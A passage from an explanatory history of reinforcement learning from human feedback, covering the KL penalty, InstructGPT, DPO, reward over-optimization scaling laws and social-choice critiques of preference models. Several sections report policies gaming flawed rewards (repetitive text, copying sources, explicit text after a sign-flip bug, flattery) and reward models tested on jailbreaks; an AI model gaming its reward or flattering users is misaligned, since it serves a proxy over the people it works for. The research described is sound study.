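Here π is the policy in training and ρ is the fixed model it started from. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as before, its reward falls by 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. Without this penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

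Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. For the earlier one, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered and got stuck on one note. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key. They knew that the rules were an incomplete account of good music, so they maximized

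average reward / c − KL(policy ‖ original network)

which is the RLHF objective with c in the place of β. The share of notes in excessive repetitions fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

The formula came from KL control, a branch of control theory. Jaques and colleagues measured the distance from a fixed model trained on data, whereas Wirth's group limited each policy's distance from the previous one. Language researchers needed the distance from a fixed model. This borrowing is as well documented as any in the method's history.

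Even with the penalty, a network could still exploit a flawed reward. When the same team rewarded a network for designing drug-like molecules, it learned to score well by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add more penalties by hand.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then rewarded signs that people enjoyed the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and how often they typed "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum number of words. With it, chatbots became polite and cheerful, and the best total rating from human testers rose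 from 11.9 to 14.7 out of 35. But the testers didn't rate these conversations higher than those with the original model, which had no reinforcement learning.

### Smart copiers and a reversed sign

Ziegler's team asked people to choose the best of four texts, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The loss for a choice b was

−log( e^r(x, b) / sum of e^r(x, y) over the four options )

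This is Luce's choice rule with four options. An earlier version of the project had used ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, many scores bunched at 7 and 8, and labelers' standards drifted as the policy changed. Christiano had predicted the drift a few years earlier in "Efficient feedback".

The first tasks were to continue a passage from a novel in a happy or a vividly descriptive way. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices did not improve the results, nor did collecting choices while the model was learning.

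Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 choices, labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which worried the researchers. The model had learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of its sentences came straight from the source. Copying just the first three sentences of an article did slightly better with the labelers. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and the researchers judged 29 of the model's 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they suspected that labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to judge accuracy. On a sample of Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeler picked the same best option out of four only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time.

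In one training run, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce what people liked least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text natural. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the line.

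The accident illustrates what each term does. The KL penalty keeps a policy close to ordinary language, which includes plenty that nobody wants from a chatbot. The reward is the only term that distinguishes wanted text from unwanted text.

### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues blamed the labeling process for much of the trouble and rebuilt it in 2020. They trained labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so chance alone would give 50% agreement, and these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The team also replaced continuous updates to the reward model with retraining between large batches of comparisons, which made labelers' mistakes and bugs in the code easier to catch.

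The dataset had 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the models trained on it had up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Longer summaries had an advantage, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. The same model summarized news articles well without any training on news.

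The result doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because the imitating models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The team couldn't afford to commission an equivalent number of high-quality ones. Labeling took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took 320 GPU-days.

When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training a policy against this reward model therefore somewhat favored wordy summaries.

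### Following instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for, producing InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

1. They wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
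2. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt at once.
3. The policy trained against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with no new human judgments.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. The researchers reduced this side effect by mixing in the original task of predicting web text. The full quantity to maximize became

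average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(web text)

where ρ is the model from the first step and γ sets the weight of the web text.

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. About 73% of the time, they chose InstructGPT over a model that had only imitated demonstrations, which is the most relevant figure for the value of comparisons. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when summarizing or answering questions about a given text (21% against 41%), but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

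The three language papers dropped or reduced some parts of the 2017 method. None relied on active query selection. Feedback during learning came in occasional batches instead of continuously, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Pretraining probably made this possible, because the models' early answers already resembled their later ones, while an untrained Atari agent behaves differently from a trained one.

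### Translators and summarizers without the safety motive

Researchers in machine translation were already working towards something similar before 2017. A translation service can't expect a user to supply the correct translation, but the user might rate the one on the screen. Such a rating is called bandit feedback, because the system learns the value of only the output it tried. From 2016, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and others developed algorithms that learn from this feedback, including some that use relative judgments of two outputs, and tested them with simulated feedback.

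Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the simulation with people. They collected five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons of translations, trained reward models on them, and used a reward model to improve a neural translator. They had applied nearly the full method to language a year before Ziegler's paper, though at a much smaller scale. They took their way of learning from comparisons from the 2017 experiment.

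Once the researchers had adjusted for each rater's use of the scale, ratings were more reliable than comparisons and easier to learn from, and ratings of just 800 translations were enough to improve the translator. This agrees with what Benton and Gallacher found for essays. Ziegler's team had trouble with ratings in the same period, but it was hiring many freelancers and its policy kept changing, both of which make it harder to adjust for raters' habits.

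Feedback from ordinary users was less helpful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) notes that ratings in an e-commerce site's logs had been too noisy for a translation system to learn from. It also criticizes OpenAI's papers for promoting comparisons without evaluating their reliability. This criticism is a little harsh, since both language papers reported agreement rates, but neither systematically tested comparisons against ratings.

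In summarization, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained a reward model on human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, then trained a policy against it. People preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. The paper came out in the same month as that of Ziegler and colleagues, who describe it as concurrent work. It used absolute ratings rather than comparisons, and far less data than Ziegler and colleagues did.

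Jaques's chatbots used less of the method, because their rewards were formulas that the researchers wrote rather than a reward model fitted to human choices. The team cited the 2017 experiment as an example of asking people to press buttons, which they thought would not scale. In their test, a chatbot trained on users' votes got a total rating of 13.0, compared with 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of users' replies, though the margins of error overlap. Rewarding whatever puts users in a good mood risks producing flattery, a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

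Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the work on dialogue and translation influenced OpenAI's language papers, but the KL penalty is the only specific part of the method they connect to it. By 2019, several groups were training language systems on learned or implicit human preferences for purely practical reasons. OpenAI's work stands out for its scale, its general-purpose models and its attention to how the labels went wrong.

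### How far a policy can go

Stiennon's team had found that people liked the summaries less as training continued to raise the predicted reward. Measuring this relationship precisely would have taken a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold standard" reward model of six billion parameters, which labeled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

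They measured distance as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy. The gold score rose and then fell, following

picking the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the score has fallen back to its starting value. The researchers fitted the first formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

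Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones but did not exploit the reward model more.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher predicted reward at a given distance but, surprisingly, did not improve the gold score there. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. Their experiment also can't measure errors that people make, such as approving of a robot hand that only appears to hold an object, because it treats the gold model as right by definition.

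Later work has reduced over-optimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that averaging several reward models helps, as it did in McKinney's grid world, but that some reward hacking remains because the models can make the same mistakes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their simplified theory, the greatest possible improvement from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as

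√( min( log M, K ) )

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore allows only about 0.69 (log 2) more units of KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40%.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and smaller reward models trained on its choices. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the best achievable score when the judge made no errors, and about 95–96% when it made random errors. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and never trained a policy. Comparisons gathered from an improving policy, as in the 2017 experiment, might help more than the formula suggests.

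### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Their derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) takes four steps.

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

   π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

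   It takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Ziegler's team had used this formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the optimum.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).
3. Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out.
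4. Putting that difference into the usual reward model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

   loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / ρ(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / ρ(rejected) ) )

The third step works because a scale built from comparisons has an arbitrary zero for each prompt, and DPO hides the incalculable Z(x) there.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, so the policy in effect gives the person's choice a probability of 53%. The loss is still high, so training will increase this difference further.

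DPO needs no reinforcement learning algorithm and generates no new answers during training. On models with up to six billion parameters, it matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short conversations. DPO has become popular, and it keeps the Bradley–Terry model but drops the separate reward model, which is a reason to trace the origins of the two separately.

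Removing the reward model doesn't remove over-optimization, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, one of which replaces the logistic loss with the ranking SVM's penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak KL constraint, models were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once. Over-optimization must therefore come at least partly from learning from limited comparisons, whether they are used to train a reward model or the policy itself.

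### Comparisons beside newer kinds of feedback

Human comparisons now share their role with three other sources of feedback.

A language model can also make the comparisons in place of people. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a list of written principles and asked it which of two answers was less harmful. They then trained a reward model on its choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. AI-generated labels cost less than human ones and are easy to produce in large numbers, but they pass on the judging model's biases, and people still have to write the principles and check the results.

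Rubrics return to absolute ratings. An expert or a model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to seek urgent care. A language model checks the answer against each one, and the weighted total is the reward. As with an examiner's mark scheme, anyone can see why an answer lost points, but an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the key or run tests on a piece of code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with such automatic checks in 2025, and avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit them. But in a later stage it used reward models trained on preferences to make the model helpful and harmless in general conversation.

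That division of labor is sensible, since comparisons remain useful for tone, clarity and open-ended requests, where no test or answer key exists. Companies rarely publish how much they use each method, but Aouad and colleagues still describe learning a model of users' preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as a typical part of training in 2026. Their own experiment shows how much the role of human judges has shrunk. They took their prompts from a public collection of about 140,000 human votes on chatbot answers, but a reward model supplied all 300,000 comparisons.

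## Assumptions that reward models inherited

Most developers still fit preference comparisons, whether made by people or language models, with a formula designed for taste tests and tournaments. In those settings, the same few items were compared many times, and statisticians could check whether a single scale described the results. The comparisons used to train language models are very different and violate several of the formula's assumptions, some more harmfully than others.

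### Most answers appear in one comparison

When Chatbot Arena had 130 models and 1.7 million votes, each model had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that this gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, while estimating a separate score for each of N players takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Bradley and Terry's own method would fail on such data, because no comparison links one pair of answers to another and every winner is unbeaten.

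Reward models can score items that have never been compared because they compute scores from features that items share. Statisticians have done the same since 1973, when Springall modeled a player's strength as a weighted sum of features. Sports analysts can rate a new team this way from its lineup or funding before it has played.

Sun and colleagues proved that this also works for neural networks. With enough comparisons, the differences between learned rewards approach the true ones, provided that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that the true reward is a smooth function of the features. But the proof promises little about realistic amounts of data. Leaving out logarithmic terms, its limit on the error shrinks as

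n^(−k/(k + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and k measures how well-behaved the reward is. With 2,000 features and a k of 4, a thousand times more data lowers the limit by about 1.4%. Reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so the features from pretraining probably make their task much easier than the theorem's worst case.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. A developer who generates 500 answers and keeps the best one only needs the scores to be in the right order. They therefore tried a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier takes only one answer from a comparison and predicts whether it won. The classifier's confidence serves as the score.

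They compared the Bradley–Terry model with the classifier in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. The labels came from other reward models, with simulated errors. The classifier generally did better, but in the paper's longer version, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In a plain-language account, Sun, Shen and Ton call the two methods comparable in most experiments. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore seems less essential than its popularity suggests.

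The argument about order applies to picking the best of several answers, which is how the researchers tested their models. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

Comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when a model's answers to one prompt were very similar. Same-prompt comparisons leave each prompt's answers on a separate scale, and cross-prompt comparisons would also link those scales. But a person might find it meaningless to compare a poem with a tax answer, even though a reward model can score both on one scale.

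### One scale for judges who disagree

Suppose 70% of judges like concise answers and 30% like detailed ones. Each group's latent scores favor its preferred answer by 2 points, so its members choose that answer 88% of the time. The concise answer wins

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 65.2%

of all comparisons, and the pooled fit gives it a lead of log(0.652 / 0.348) = 0.63. Neither group holds that view. A single group of people with a weak preference for concise answers would have produced the same number.

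Policy training then magnifies the concise answer's lead. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the concise answer e^(0.63/0.1), or about 540, times as often as the detailed one. The 30% of people who prefer detail therefore get a detailed answer about 0.2% of the time.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's usefulness by 1 point for a high-income student and raises it by 10 for a low-income student. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average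 effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to avoid them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from preference comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let people with extreme preferences dominate.

With three or more answers, the pooled fit acts as a voting rule. Given unlimited data and a free score for each answer, it ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's chess paper. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

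| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The fit puts B first and predicts that it would beat A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. Without C, which every judge considers worse than B, A would come first. C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B, and language models produce paraphrases easily, so the ranking can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies, which requires choosing a measure of similarity.

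B is a reasonable compromise, since no judge ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But a developer may not realize that B wins because of the loss function. Many developers also reduce each set of votes to the majority's verdict before fitting the model, and in this example that routine data-cleaning step would put A first instead.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should decide deliberately whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other group decisions, has long examined these questions.

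Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. Suppose length is the only feature. Everyone prefers a correct answer of 110 words to a wrong one of 100, but in most other pairs people prefer the shorter answer. The model therefore gives length a negative weight and scores the wrong answer higher. The Bradley–Terry model would never do this if each answer had a separate score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is rare, but any standard voting rule would respect it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the usual fitting method.

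Better features would fix the example about length, but they can expose a different problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can match. Suppose three judges rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model can't detect this cycle. If they can, matching the preferences would require the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A to each equal log 2, but these differences must add up to zero.

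In tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, adding features reduced the first kind of error and increased the second, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This doesn't show that richer features are harmful in themselves. A model can give a feature no weight, so adding one can't worsen the best possible fit to the same comparisons. Any increase in total error must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the reward.

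### Equal noise for every answer

The Bradley–Terry model, like Thurstone's Case V, assumes that judgments of every answer are equally noisy. Under this assumption, a 52–48 vote can only mean that two answers are about equally good, although in practice it might also mean that one is much better for some people and much worse for others.

Several recent reward models predict a spread as well as a score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use

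P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where r is an answer's average score, s is its spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network supplying the averages and spreads. The borrowing is explicit, as Fang and colleagues credit Thurstone's 1927 paper.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already used the same formula to look for hidden disagreement. They trained reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

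| Training comparisons and score | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Identifies the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score from a normal curve | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, cautious score from a free-form distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

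The cautious score is the value that an answer's score has only a 1% chance of falling below, so it penalizes answers on which the two criteria conflict. Learning the spread did not help by itself. With the average score instead, both new models gave the harmful answer the higher score more than 30% of the time.

Comparisons alone can't determine the units of the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. Thurstone also had to choose a unit, which is harmless when all the answers share a scale. But when only answers to the same prompt are compared, each prompt can in effect have its own unit, so a large spread on one prompt may not mean the same thing as a large spread on another.

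Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two absolute judgments of each answer: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If it cleared the low bar only 69% of the time, its average would still be 1 but its spread would be 2.

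The researchers report better reward models and policies on four datasets where judges often disagreed. However, the absolute judgments came from other reward models or language models. If a single model is used to judge which answers meet the thresholds, its labels contain no direct information about how much people disagree, so that information still has to come from split votes in the comparisons.

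### Circular preferences and games

Circular preferences are a problem only for methods that give each answer a score. A general preference model takes two answers and directly predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent circular preferences. But it doesn't identify the best answer, so the policy needs a different goal.

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, that goal is the equilibrium of a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

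maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both players.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A first because it has the highest average win rate, 60%, but a policy that always answered A would lose to one that always answered C. The equilibrium policy answers A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven, and no opponent can beat that mixture more than half the time.

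Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and colleagues that favors this approach. Gölz and colleagues judge a method by its worst case, comparing the average satisfaction it achieves with the highest average possible. When people's choices respond sharply to differences in quality, the equilibrium has the best guarantee possible from one anonymous comparison per person. The ordinary method's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

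The equilibrium still doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split, A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium policy always gives A, which 40% of the judges rank last. Serving both groups would require knowing who belongs to which. If each person answers only once, a 50–50 vote could come from a population with no preference or from two opposing camps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population.

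### Whether there is a preference to measure

These repairs all assume that judges have preferences that their answers can reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on six decades of research in survey methods and psychology to argue that judges often have no such preferences.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly on several issues. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

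People can also construct a preference while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people might choose one option over another but rate the rejected option higher when asked to rate both. Describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate leads to different choices than describing it by its 10% mortality rate. John Zaller suggested that people hold many considerations about a political topic and answer from whichever are on their minds.

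Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, the researchers found 683 cases of one person rating nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

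The paper also reports a higher figure for PluriHarms, where 36% of paired ratings differed by at least 15 points. In more than half of those pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so many of the differences were reasonable.

The study found that less consistent people rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The study concludes that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. The scale's upper limit may be a simpler explanation for part of the correlation, because someone who rates every prompt near 100 will look very consistent.

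Both datasets also consist of absolute ratings. Someone might rate two answers 80 and 70 one day and 60 and 50 the next, but prefer the same answer both times. The study is therefore weaker evidence about pairwise comparisons.

Inconsistent answers can still contain information. Someone who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which a choice model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and agree that judgments are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. They object that the model treats a weak preference, a random click and a reaction to wording as the same kind of noise. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent answers would produce better reward models.

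The argument is more convincing for contested values than for obvious differences in quality. A person may have no settled view on whether a chatbot's neutral answer about a celebrity is balanced or evasive, but can still tell when a summary gets the facts wrong.

### Which checks developers use

AI developers have adopted some of the checks that psychologists and examiners use. The OpenAI teams that trained models to summarize measured how often labelers agreed with researchers. Researchers also routinely test reward models' predictions on comparisons held back from training. Some newer public datasets, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, include several judgments of each pair, although Fang and colleagues say that developers usually reduce split votes to a single majority label.

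Asking the same person twice is much rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the more widely used ones seldom contain repeated or reworded questions. Even repetition wouldn't reveal that one judge takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, since each could answer consistently. Survey researchers look for such differences by interviewing people about how they understood a question or by testing whether the question works differently in different groups.

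The way developers collect comparisons also rules out some checks. When each answer appears in only one pair, developers can't count circular triads or calculate a misfit statistic for each answer, as examiners do for essays. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT ranked several answers to each prompt, but a ranking can't contain a circular triad, even if the labeler's pairwise choices would have.

Repeating a small share of comparisons would take little extra work and could settle some of these questions. In the example of concise and detailed answers, 65% of judgments favored the concise one. Judges should repeat their earlier choice about 79% of the time if they belong to two opposing camps, but only about 55% of the time if they all share the same weak preference. A few hundred repeated comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two cases, as long as the judges didn't remember their first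 answers.

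## How much was new when the cases are compared

Most parts of the 2017 method have precedents, but no earlier method had all of them. In the table, BPR is the recommender trained on purchases, TAMER is the agent trained by live approval, and "short clips" is the method of Wilson's team. "Part" means a method had something close to the feature listed, such as comparisons inferred from ratings, or a real judge who was an expert.

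| | Thurstone 1927 | Bradley–Terry 1952 | Elo 1960 | RankNet 2005 | BPR 2009 | TAMER 2009 | Adaptive school judging 2012 | APRIL 2012 | Short clips 2012 | E-puck and Nao robots 2013–14 | Atari and robots 2017 | InstructGPT 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparisons | yes | yes | part | part | part | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Model of choice | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
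| 3. Score for new items | – | – | – | yes | part | yes | – | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Policy trained on the score | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | part | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Active query selection | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 6. Feedback during learning | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | part |
| 7. Real, non-expert judges | yes | part | – | part | part | yes | part | – | – | part | yes | yes |
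| 8. Deep networks at scale | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Documented borrowing from | – | – | – | – | – | – | Thurstone, Bradley–Terry | search ranking, recommenders | – | APRIL | Bradley–Terry, APRIL, short clips, 2014 robot work | 2017 method |
| Resemblance only | – | Thurstone | Thurstone, Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, RankNet | – | – | – | Thurstone | – | Thurstone, Elo, RankNet, BPR, TAMER, school judging | – |

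By 2012, every part except deep networks at scale had appeared somewhere, which made seven of the eight. APRIL had five of them. In 2013 Akrour and colleagues added a sixth, a model of the judge's mistakes, and had a person supply the answers for their e-puck robot. Andras Kupcsik's 2015 handover study went further by letting the recipients judge. The 2017 experiment was the first in the table with all eight parts, and deep networks were the only part without an earlier example.

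The 2017 column is full partly because the list of parts came from the 2017 method. InstructGPT has fewer of these parts, yet it led directly to ChatGPT. So the table shows which parts had precedents, but not how much each mattered.

Surveys disagree about whom to credit for RLHF. Lambert describes the 2017 paper as introducing it, while Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to the two groups of 2011. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) credits the 2017 team with paying more attention to reward models that generalize. That is a difference of degree, since search engines and APRIL already had scoring functions that worked on new items.

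### The case that it was assembly

The argument that safety researchers mainly combined known methods starts with their own description of their work. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it fitted a recent trend of scaling reward learning to deep networks. They cited papers from 2016 and 2017 that had done this for inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning, which left learning from preferences as an obvious next candidate.

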